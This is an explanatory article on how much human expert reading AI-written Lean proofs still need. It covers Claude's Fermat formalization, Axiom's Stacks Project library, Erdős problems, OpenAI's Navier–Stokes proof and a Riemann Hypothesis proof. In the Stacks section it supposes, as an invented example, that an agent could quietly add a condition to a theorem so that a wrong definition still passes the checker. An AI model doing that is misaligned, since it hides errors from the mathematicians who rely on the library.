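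The proofs take different routes after the opening. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. Imperial's proof is more modern, and Taylor constructed it with Buzzard's advice on what would be easy or hard in Lean. The goal of the Imperial project's current phase is to reduce the theorem to deep results known by the late 1980s, and to assume those for now.

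Buzzard received a grant of £1 million for five years. The Next Web calculates that Claude's output would have cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, although Anthropic's real costs were probably different. The two sums cover different work. Buzzard's grant commits him to contributing basic number theory to Mathlib and creating a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's published files contain no comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping and the team removed them before release.

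### A library of 7,654 pages

People consult the Stacks Project as a reference, and a formal version is useful only if they can consult that too. Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia, started the project in 2005, and others have contributed ever since. It runs from college-level algebra to the most advanced parts of algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated its roughly 7,654 pages, working in a loose hierarchy and finding many of their own tasks. Ashvin Swaminathan, who works at Axiom, told Mehta that algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics. The company wants AI agents to build on the result.

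The proofs in these 16 million lines need no more human reading than Claude's proofs do. The definitions and statements do need it, because anyone who cites a theorem from the library relies on it to mean what the original text means. In the Fermat project, the fixed last line prevented bad definitions from doing any damage. The Stacks Project has no such line, and its Lean version is supposed to match thousands of pages of English.

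An invented example shows how a mistake in a definition could go undetected. A ring is a set whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply. A local ring has exactly one maximal ideal, a particular kind of subset. If an agent wrote "at most one" instead, the definition would also include the ring whose only element is 0, which has no maximal ideal. Many theorems about local rings also hold for this ring, so their proofs would still pass. Other theorems would fail, such as one that uses the maximal ideal to construct a field, and the failure should reveal the mistake. But the agent also writes the Lean version of that theorem, so it could add the condition that the ring has more than one element, and the kernel would accept the proof.

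A large library tests its definitions heavily because so many theorems use them. A badly wrong definition of a local ring would cause trouble on hundreds of pages. Hong, Axiom's chief executive, told Mehta that the company wanted definitions that do "not fight with each other", and connecting them probably exposed many errors. This protection is weaker when the same agents may adjust both the definitions and the theorems. A human reader is then most useful where the Lean version has a condition that the original lacks.

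It is unclear how much of the library people have reviewed. According to Mehta, one of Axiom's Lean experts at first taught the agents a human sense of taste, and Hong said the agents later picked it up on their own. Taste helps organize a library, but a well-organized library can still contain a wrong definition. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* describes the proof assistant's check but does not state who compared the Lean statements with the English ones, or how many they compared. Mehta quotes the mathematician Peter Woit as saying there is "nothing else really comparable" to the original Stacks Project, but Woit was not praising Axiom's translation.

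An audit of machine-written statements from a different system gives some reason for caution. Bourigault and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their originals. That figure can't be applied to Axiom's library, but even a 1% error rate would leave a library of this size with well over a hundred wrong statements.

### How long the reading would take

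The time needed to read the library can only be estimated roughly. If the Stacks Project averages two statements per page and one definition every two pages, it contains 15,308 statements and 3,827 definitions. If an expert needs 10 minutes to compare a statement with its original and 30 minutes for a definition, the statements take about 2,550 hours and the definitions about 1,915. The total is about 4,465 hours, or two and a half working years.

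In the formula N × (s + D) + K, s is 10 minutes and D averages 7.5 minutes, since four statements share each definition. Both formalizations use the same kernel and other tools, so the table leaves out K.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Stacks Project |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 16 million |
| Statements to read | 1 | 15,308 (assumed) |
| New definitions to read | 0 | 3,827 (assumed) |
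| Expert reading time | 10 minutes | 4,465 hours |
| The same if every proof were ten times as long | 10 minutes | 4,465 hours |
| The same with ten times as many statements and definitions | not applicable | 44,650 hours |

In both columns, the checking time per result does not depend on the length of the proof. Each Stacks statement takes 17.5 minutes to check, but a user who wants to trust the whole library needs all of them checked, so the total time matters.

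Refereeing 7,654 pages at the 1.5 hours a page assumed earlier would take about 11,500 hours, so formal checking saves a little over 60% of the work. This advantage is much smaller than for Fermat's theorem, and it depends on the assumptions. The reading takes only about 1,100 hours if there is one statement per page at 5 minutes and one definition on every fourth page at 15 minutes. It takes about 17,900 hours, more than refereeing, if there are four statements per page at 20 minutes each and one definition per page at an hour. Mathlib already has some of the basic definitions, such as that of a scheme, the central object of modern algebraic geometry, and the reader can skip these wherever Axiom used them.

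Prove2Me's method could speed up each comparison. An AI model that has not seen the source translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, as in the test of Herald's translations, but here a person rather than a second model compares this "read-back" with the original. In one published example, the read-back included a note that the Lean statement also covered the case n = 0, which a hurried reader might have missed. The reader must still trust the model's translation, since an error in the read-back could hide an error in the Lean code.

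Reading a sample would take even less time. If an expert picked 300 statements at random, spent 50 hours on them and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1%. But up to 150 others could still be wrong, and a user wouldn't know which. Random sampling also doesn't account for how many theorems an error affects. A wrong definition near the beginning could affect thousands of later theorems, so it would make sense to read the most heavily used definitions first.

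Such reading will soon cost more than the formalization, if it doesn't already. Chen and colleagues report that contributors to Prove2Me took 13 days to formalize a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in decision-making under uncertainty, producing 151,000 lines. They put the cost at $400 in consumer subscriptions. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, $400 would pay an expert to read for four hours.

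People can sometimes use a library without reading it. Suppose a mathematician proves a new result about whole numbers using 500 theorems from Axiom's library. If the statement of the result uses only Mathlib's definitions, the 500 theorems are intermediate steps, like Claude's, and nobody has to read them. If the statement uses 30 of Axiom's own definitions, the reader has to vet those 30, which takes 15 hours at half an hour each.

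### Mathlib's reviewers

Mathlib's volunteer reviewers have already done this kind of vetting for its own definitions, but they have little time to spare. The Next Web, drawing on Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, reports around 3,000 open pull requests (proposed changes), with more than 600 active in the review queue. Mathlib does not currently accept reviews by AI systems. Its reviewers are also reluctant to look at AI-written code, because most such submissions have been poor.

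Suppose Mathlib had 30 reviewers who each spent five hours a week reviewing and read 300 lines an hour. These figures are invented, but at that rate the reviewers would cover 45,000 lines a week. Claude's proof, which has about 10.5 million lines excluding boilerplate, would take them four and a half years, and Axiom's library would take almost seven years.

These figures grow with the length of the proofs, unlike the expert checking cost. Mathlib's reviewers read proofs as well as statements, although the kernel has already checked them, because the maintainers have to keep the library working and want other people to be able to reuse it. When Anthropic asked Claude what might keep its proof out of Mathlib, the answer, which Anthropic published, was mostly about maintenance:

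- More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Only two files in Mathlib do.
- About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement from another file. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.
- Moving the project to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the main proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.
- The main theorems cover special cases, whereas Mathlib wants a general theorem, proved once.

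None of this casts doubt on Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would make the files a burden to maintain. Mathlib's rules allow contributors to use AI if they disclose it and understand everything the AI has written. The second requirement is enough to rule out submitting millions of lines that nobody has read. Claude suggested that people could instead write general versions of the most useful parts for Mathlib, using Claude's files as a reference. Part of the Imperial project already works this way, since its members write general material to Mathlib's standard and move it there as they go.

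Machine-written libraries can also grow outside Mathlib, which suggests a separate repository for projects that want to move quickly. Prove2Me collects its results in a shared library called Formalpedia, and a project called Tau Ceti is building an AI-written library on top of Mathlib, in which humans review only the definitions and main statements. Users then don't have to read the proofs, but they still need to know which definitions somebody has reviewed. If ten geometers each vetted the same 30 definitions from Axiom's library, they would spend 150 hours in total. A public record of the first geometer's review could save the other nine 135 of those hours, provided they trusted the first.

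## Erdős problems and Navier–Stokes: whether the right statement was proved

Nobody disputes what Fermat's Last Theorem means, so Buzzard could concentrate on whether Anthropic's proof was genuine. For many open problems, an expert must first settle what the question is. Rute (2025) pointed out in *Checking large AI generated projects* that the usual automatic tests for a long machine-written proof don't check whether the statement is correct.

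AI systems have proved statements that published texts ask for, both in work on the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and on the Navier–Stokes problem about moving fluids. In each case, people disagreed, or could reasonably disagree, about whether the system had answered the question that mattered.

### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

Erdős posed hundreds of problems in papers and collections. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gathers them on a website, where each has a number and a discussion page. According to an August 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes worded a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. On the site, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

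Nguyễn (2025) wrote in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean chat server on 30 November 2025, that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős problem 124 by itself.

The problem concerns numbers formed by choosing any distinct powers of each base in a set and adding them all up. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 is 9 + 3 + 1 (powers of 3) plus 7 (a power of 7). Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be formed this way whenever the bases d are all at least 3 and the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, these fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

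Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives two versions in Lean, one after the other.

| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Problem collections by Erdős alone, 1997 | A paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 |
| Powers of d allowed | 1, d, d², … | Only dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹, …, for a fixed k of at least 1 |
| Common factors | No condition | No number above 1 may divide every base |
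| Aristotle's proof | Settles it | Appears to have no bearing on it |

The main difference is whether the sums may use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. The condition on common factors follows from this, because if all the bases are even and 1 is not available, every sum is even and no odd number can appear.

With the 1s included, the problem has a short solution. It starts by listing all the allowed powers in order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries in such a list if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all the entries before it by more than 1.

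To check the condition, take any entry x and any base d. The powers of d below x are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is the first power that is at least x. They add up to

(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, which completes the proof. The result holds for every positive whole number, not just the large ones.

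The harder version leaves out the smallest powers of every base, including all the 1s, so the first number in the list is at least 3. The condition in Brown's criterion then fails immediately.

### How Bloom identified the version

Buzzard replied on the chat server 41 minutes after Nguyễn's message. He wrote that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the statement before "everyone goes crazy". He had not read it carefully but thought there was some issue with Google DeepMind's formal version. He also wanted to know whether the solution was already in the literature.

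Bloom's answer appeared there at 12:01, about three hours after the first message. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But he explained that Erdős had asked two versions, and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. He thought the solved version was about as hard as a competition problem and that probably nobody had thought about it seriously, since he himself had just put it on the site and moved on.

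The Lean statement was not at fault. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, believed the statement faithfully formalized a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's page. The article also quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof in a matter of hours.

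Bloom suspected that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it in 1997, but he called this pure speculation. He noted, as a point against it, that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it.

Comparator would have accepted a correct proof of either version, given the matching challenge file. Only someone who knew both sources could tell there were two questions. In the formula for the expert checking cost, noticing this counts toward s, the time spent on the statement, but it involves much more than reading a line of Lean. The three hours on the chat server were waiting time, and nobody recorded how long Bloom worked. A mathematician without his knowledge of the sources might have needed days to find the other version, or might never have looked for it.

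### Problem 728 and the unit distances

A few weeks later, Aristotle was involved in a case, Problem 728, where the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The question is roughly whether a + b can exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n.

The question is trivial if read too literally. If a equals n, then a!·b! and n!·(a + b − n)! are the same number, so the first always divides the second. Someone has to decide which extra conditions exclude such cases without changing the problem Erdős meant.

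*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a first proof from Aristotle on 4 January 2026. Aristotle then worked from a further answer by GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, and produced a formal proof of the revised reading on 6 January. Alexeev ran Aristotle again the same day to simplify the proof, and the writeup's author used ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematics. The final theorem requires both a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a small positive ε, so neither can equal n.

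The writeup calls this the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. People didn't write the proof, but they helped decide which question it should answer, partly after seeing an attempt. Reviewing an attempt is a sensible way to find loopholes, but it means the statement can still change while the prover is working on it.

Two people can also formalize the same conjecture at different strengths. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that n points in the plane have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance exactly 1, for some constant C. A package on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, contains a disproof, which shows that for every C there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed this bound. Its documentation includes a warning that a problem in another Lean collection requires a stronger result, in which the exponent of n exceeds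 1 by a fixed amount.

The fixed gain is stronger because C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows and so eventually falls below any fixed amount, though n may have to be extremely large. With C = 1 and a gain of 0.01, for example, log log n has to exceed 100. Both statements disprove Erdős's conjecture and would probably get the same headline, but a mathematician who wanted to use the stronger bound elsewhere would need to know which one the package proves.

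### The Formal Conjectures repository

One way to reduce such confusion is to write and review the formal statement before anyone attempts a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of statements prepared this way, maintained by Google DeepMind and covering many areas of mathematics. It contains Lean statements of open conjectures and of solved problems whose solutions have not yet been formalized. Contributors keep correcting and extending the collection, so the maintainers also publish frozen, numbered selections. Two provers can then attempt exactly the same statements, even if someone has since corrected one of them in the main collection.

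Later users can share the work of this reading. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures from 65 Erdős problems, takes 50 of its statements from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and one of the benchmark's authors compared each with the original problem. The same author also had to choose among the existing statements, since Formal Conjectures often lists several variants of one problem.

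The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A prover in this benchmark must prove or disprove a given statement, so the benchmark splits the question into three conjectures, one for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle the question, but a disproof would be a real advance that still left open whether it is 6 or 7. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that the usual axioms of mathematics might not determine the answer.

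Formal Conjectures can only include problems that somebody can state formally. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard cited the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another problem with a million-dollar prize. It claims that two numbers attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At the time, Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either number. Myers concluded that the collection is "massively biased" towards subjects whose definitions Mathlib already has.

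The repository therefore also contains definitions of its own. In December 2025 it had more than 4,000 lines of material intended for Mathlib, and anyone reading a statement that uses some of this material must examine that material too. Yaël Dillies said that Google DeepMind was paying for work on difficult definitions that many Erdős problems use, such as those of random graphs and planar graphs. This work includes proving basic facts about each definition, much as the Liquid Tensor team did with its examples. Myers observed that a few facts may be enough to trust a definition, but that proving hard theorems with it requires many more.

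Counting solved problems is difficult for the same reasons. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, examined a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, which by the end of June 2026 listed 184 problems with some formalization and 77 with an AI-assisted literature search. The survey also rejects 13 successes in 700 problems as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that a system found in old papers and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

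### Standards for a claimed solution

Rute (2025) started the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* a month after the announcement about problem 124. Amateurs had begun to offer Lean files as evidence for their proofs, and professional mathematicians were having AI systems translate arguments outside their own fields. Rute thought the Lean community had no clear standard for accepting either.

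He wanted clear public guidance, agreed challenge files for important open problems, and thorough testing of comparator, which he believed was still in beta. The challenge files should use only Mathlib, so that readers have as few unfamiliar definitions as possible to inspect. He also warned that every additional axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A file that assumes a difficult published theorem may still be useful, but the reader has to check that assumption as carefully as the conclusion.

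Elliot Glazer suggested a website where anyone could paste in a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The site would either congratulate the visitor or display the first thing wrong with the file. He thought people had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis thoroughly, but suggested starting with a less famous problem in case the site had bugs. Buzzard doubted that cranks would read any guidance and thought they would believe the language model that had encouraged them.

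Chow pointed out that the formal statement of a famous conjecture is easier to check. Many people know what the conjecture should mean, and one careful challenge file can serve everyone who claims a proof. A technical lemma in a new preprint has no such file. Even with an honest and helpful author, an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that the lemma's Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Chow proposed leaving these lemmas aside for now, but most mathematical results are like them, and AI systems can now produce formal proofs of them in large numbers.

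### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes problem looks like Chow's favourable case. The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. OpenAI announced a solution with a Lean proof on 8 September 2026, amid a dispute over credit with two mathematicians working on related equations.

The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid at every point and time:

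∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The terms on the right are friction (whose strength is the viscosity ν), the push of the pressure, and an external force f, such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed. The question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

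OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running on an unreleased model found the proof. The company gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. After one group found a blow-up for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it.

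The fluid in the proof starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards while stretching into a long, thin shape. The central region shrinks and speeds up until its speed is unbounded, but the total energy stays finite.

### Four ways to solve the official problem

In *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements. In the periodic versions, the flow repeats at regular intervals in every direction.

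| Statement | Space | Force | What a solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | Zero | Every permitted smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever, with bounded energy |
| B | Periodic | Zero | Every smooth periodic start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth, chosen by the solver | Some start and force allow no flow that stays smooth forever with bounded energy |
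| D | Periodic | Smooth, chosen by the solver | Some start and force allow no flow that stays smooth forever |

OpenAI claims C and D. Its agents' proof of C does not contradict A, because A concerns only fluids with no external force. A blow-up with zero force would prove C and also refute A, since zero is a smooth force. OpenAI's proof leaves open whether A is true. It starts from a fluid at rest, which would stay at rest without a force, so that starting point alone can't help settle A.

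Statement C is difficult because the force f must be smooth. If f could be anything, a solver could invent a velocity that blows up and define f as whatever balances the equation. That force would normally become infinite as well. Fefferman rules this out by requiring f and all its derivatives to exist at all times and to fade quickly at large distances and late times.

A simpler equation for a single speed v shows how a blow-up can occur without an infinite force. If dv/dt = v² + f and the force f is zero, then v = 1/(1 − t) is a solution that becomes infinite at time 1, because the v² term makes v grow faster as it increases. Without that term, v could become infinite at time 1 only if f were unbounded. In OpenAI's fluid, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

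To prove Statement C, a solver must also show that no flow with the chosen initial velocity and force stays smooth forever with bounded energy, so finding one flow that blows up is not enough.

### Whether the forced case is the real question

A blow-up under an applied force can meet the Clay Institute's terms, since statement C in Fefferman's text explicitly permits a smooth force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as an open question. It also takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how strong the company thinks its case is. That decision is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI said it published the proof to report on its models' progress.

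Fefferman seems satisfied. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His official text gives four statements so that solvers have reasonable leeway while "retaining the heart of the problem". Specialists had also been working towards a smooth force before OpenAI began. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built blow-ups for related equations by combining infinitely many layers of flow, but the combined force was too rough to meet the official conditions. Córdoba first reacted, in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, by saying that the result would be a big surprise "if it's done".

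There is still a good case that the unforced problem is the deeper one. A proof of C does not settle whether a moving fluid can blow up when left alone. Fefferman made a similar distinction when he explained to Quanta Magazine why the official problem has no walls. With a boundary, the fluid may form a singularity by interacting with it, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning could count against a carefully designed force, even a smooth one.

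If the proof and its formal statement are right, OpenAI has solved the problem as Fefferman wrote it, but mathematicians can still regard A and B as the more important questions. OpenAI's agents found an unforced blow-up for the Euler equations, but that result doesn't carry over to Navier–Stokes, because friction tends to smooth out the flow.

### Reading the Lean version of statement C

Even if C is a legitimate target, the Lean file may not express C, and Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to check whether it does.

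The README of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository describes both theorems in ordinary language. The first is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The second is the corresponding result for the periodic case. These descriptions agree with Fefferman's statements C and D. The repository has challenge files for comparator, so outsiders can repeat the mechanical check. But the README neither lists the new definitions nor names any outside expert who has compared them with Fefferman's text.

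Such an expert would have to examine the conditions in that text, which fill about a page. Several of them need care in Lean. For example, Fefferman requires every derivative of the force f to stay within certain bounds. Mathlib gives a missing derivative the value 0, so a force with no derivative at some point could still satisfy a bound there. The formal statement must therefore separately require f to be smooth, including at the moment of the blow-up. Without this requirement, the theorem might be easy to prove.

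The definition of a solution could also be wrong. Statement C claims that no solution exists, so an overly strict definition makes it easier to prove. If the conditions contradicted each other, nothing would count as a solution, and C would be trivially true. One test is to prove in Lean that a fluid at rest with no force on it counts as a solution. This would show that the conditions don't contradict each other, but some could still be too strict.

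A definition that is too loose has the opposite effect. Fefferman requires the integral of |u|² over all of space to stay below some constant. Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so a careless version of this condition would admit flows with infinite energy. That would be a serious loophole in statement A, because a solver could offer such a flow as the solution, but it would only make C harder to prove, because the solver would have to exclude those flows too. An expert checking C should therefore look first for conditions on the solution that are too strong and conditions on the force that are too weak.

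The official text has also needed correction. In the periodic versions, Fefferman originally required the velocity to repeat in space but did not explicitly require the same of the pressure. Without that requirement, a fluid that starts at rest with no external force can stay at rest, but a pressure of −2t·x₁ also lets the whole fluid accelerate along the first axis, with speed t² everywhere. The velocity repeats because it is the same at every point, but the pressure does not, because it keeps falling along that axis. An erratum now states this condition explicitly. Without it, a Lean version of D would be harder to prove than the corrected one because it would have to exclude more flows, while a Lean version of B would accept more flows than intended.

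At least one published paper has apparently tried to use such a gap. In 2010, an editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness* wrote that the paper claimed to solve the problem by exploiting a defect in how the official text defined external forces. A discussion page is a weak source, and the editor found no independent coverage of the claim. Still, the example suggests that even the wording of a famous problem with a million-dollar prize can have a loophole.

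Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures includes *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which contains separate Lean versions of all four statements, with notes that relate the symbols to Fefferman's. Someone could try to prove in Lean that OpenAI's version of C implies Google DeepMind's. The kernel would check that proof, and a reader could then read whichever version was clearer. If the attempt failed, an expert could look at where it got stuck to find where the two versions differ. Agreement would be better evidence than one company's reading of the problem, but it would not be conclusive, because both teams might have misread the same sentence. This work should take an analyst who knows Lean hours or days.

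### About 720 manuscripts in October

Experts can set aside days for a Millennium Prize problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 720 mathematical manuscripts, only some of which came with Lean proofs.

Under the assumptions at the start, a result with a Lean proof takes 7 hours to read, and a 20-page manuscript without one takes 30 hours to referee. Actual lengths and contents vary, so the totals below are only rough estimates.

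| Share with Lean proofs (assumed) | Expert hours for 720 manuscripts | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,040 | 2.8 |
| Half | 13,320 | 7.4 |
| None | 21,600 | 12 |

Lean proofs would save much of this work, but even the smallest total is close to three years for one person. One person could not do it all anyway, because each manuscript needs a reader who knows its subject. For the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark, a single author reviewed 18 machine-written statements, all from Erdős's problems. The October release has 40 times as many manuscripts as the benchmark had statements to review.

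The 7 hours also leave out the kind of work Bloom did for problem 124. If a manuscript claims to solve an open problem, somebody has to find the original source, look for other versions, and check whether an older paper already contains the answer. At an assumed 5 hours each, this would add 3,600 hours for 720 manuscripts, whether or not they had Lean proofs. AI systems can help with the search, judging by the 77 Erdős problems in the public register. When sources state the problem differently, as they did for problem 124, an expert still has to decide which version people wanted solved.

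## The Riemann Hypothesis: 17 million lines certified in a day

Number theorists had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so nobody had to search old papers for a second version, as Bloom did for Erdős problem 124. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the formal statement and the proof are correct.

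No paper accompanied the files. Nobody had read the whole proof, and Alpöge admitted that parts of it were outside his expertise.

### The hypothesis and the primes

A standard formula predicts how many primes there are up to a given number x. For x equal to a trillion it predicts about 37.6 billion, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) it misses by only 38,262. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this error with the zeta function,

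ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The series has a finite sum only if the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, but a standard method extends the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

A zero with real part r can contribute an error of roughly xʳ to the count of primes. If r is always 1/2, the error stays close to the square root of x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis holds, the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. At a trillion this allows an error of about 1.1 million, so the actual error is well within the limit. A proof of the hypothesis guarantees the limit even for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

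### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on his Xena blog that people should ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives them in substance as follows:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
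4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Only the first question needs a mathematician who knows the subject. For the others, people choose the tools, run them and interpret the results, but they don't have to follow the argument. The communities used Buzzard's questions as the criteria for their certificate.

### The statement in Mathlib

Alpöge did not write the statement he proved. It was already in Mathlib, where, apart from the line breaks, it reads:

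```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line names a proposition (`Prop`) without asserting that it is true. The rest concerns every complex number s that meets three conditions. The underscores mean that the conditions need no names.

The first condition is that s is a zero of the zeta function. The second excludes the trivial zeros by requiring that s not equal −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on.

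The third condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Mathlib assigns it a value there anyway, as it does for derivatives that don't exist. If that value were 0, the formal statement would be false without this condition, because the real part of 1 is not 1/2. The assigned value is not 0, so the condition is only a precaution.

The last line requires the real part of s to be 1/2. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean treats 1/2 as an ordinary fraction. Whole-number division, which trivialized an olympiad problem in the FIMO benchmark, would have made it 0.

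The only definition here that needs much thought is `riemannZeta`. Mathlib constructs the function in a roundabout way that is convenient for proofs. A number theorist doesn't have to read the construction, because Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` agrees with the series wherever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. By a classical theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. The Liquid Tensor team had used the same kind of test for the real numbers, with a description that only the real numbers fit.

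### The experts who had already done the reading

Much of this work was complete by the time Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, how they had added the theory of the zeta function and related functions to Mathlib. Their project produced a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The theorem is that if a and q have no common factor, the list a, a + q, a + 2q, … contains infinitely many primes. With a = 3 and q = 4, for example, the list includes 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23.

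The proof of Dirichlet's theorem depends on delicate facts about how these functions behave near s = 1, and a badly wrong definition would probably have made it impossible. So the definitions had already passed a hard test before anyone used them to state a result that carries a million-dollar prize.

The joint statement adds that experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted Mathlib's formulation, but it doesn't name them or say how many hours they spent. Their work also makes it easier to check other formal statements besides the one Alpöge proved. A list of open problems in Lean from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the conjectures that all zeros of the zeta function are simple and that no rational linear relation holds among those with positive imaginary part. Both use `riemannZeta`, so a reader who trusts that definition only has to check the new conditions.

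Suppose, for illustration, that vetting the definitions had taken 200 hours. If Alpöge's result were the only one to use them, all 200 hours would count toward checking it. If 20 results used them, each would account for ten hours. In the formula s + D + K/N, sharing the definitions moves these hours from D, the time spent on a result's own new definitions, to K, the time divided among N results. On 20 November, D for the Riemann Hypothesis was close to zero.

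### How far the generalized version reaches

Alpöge also claims the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns Dirichlet L-functions. These replace the 1s at the top of the fractions in the zeta series with a repeating pattern of coefficients, known as a character. The length of the pattern is its modulus. One character with modulus 4 gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that the library covers every modulus and every Dirichlet character, but no wider class of functions. Alpöge treats the Extended Riemann Hypothesis as a further step and expects it to follow "with more time".

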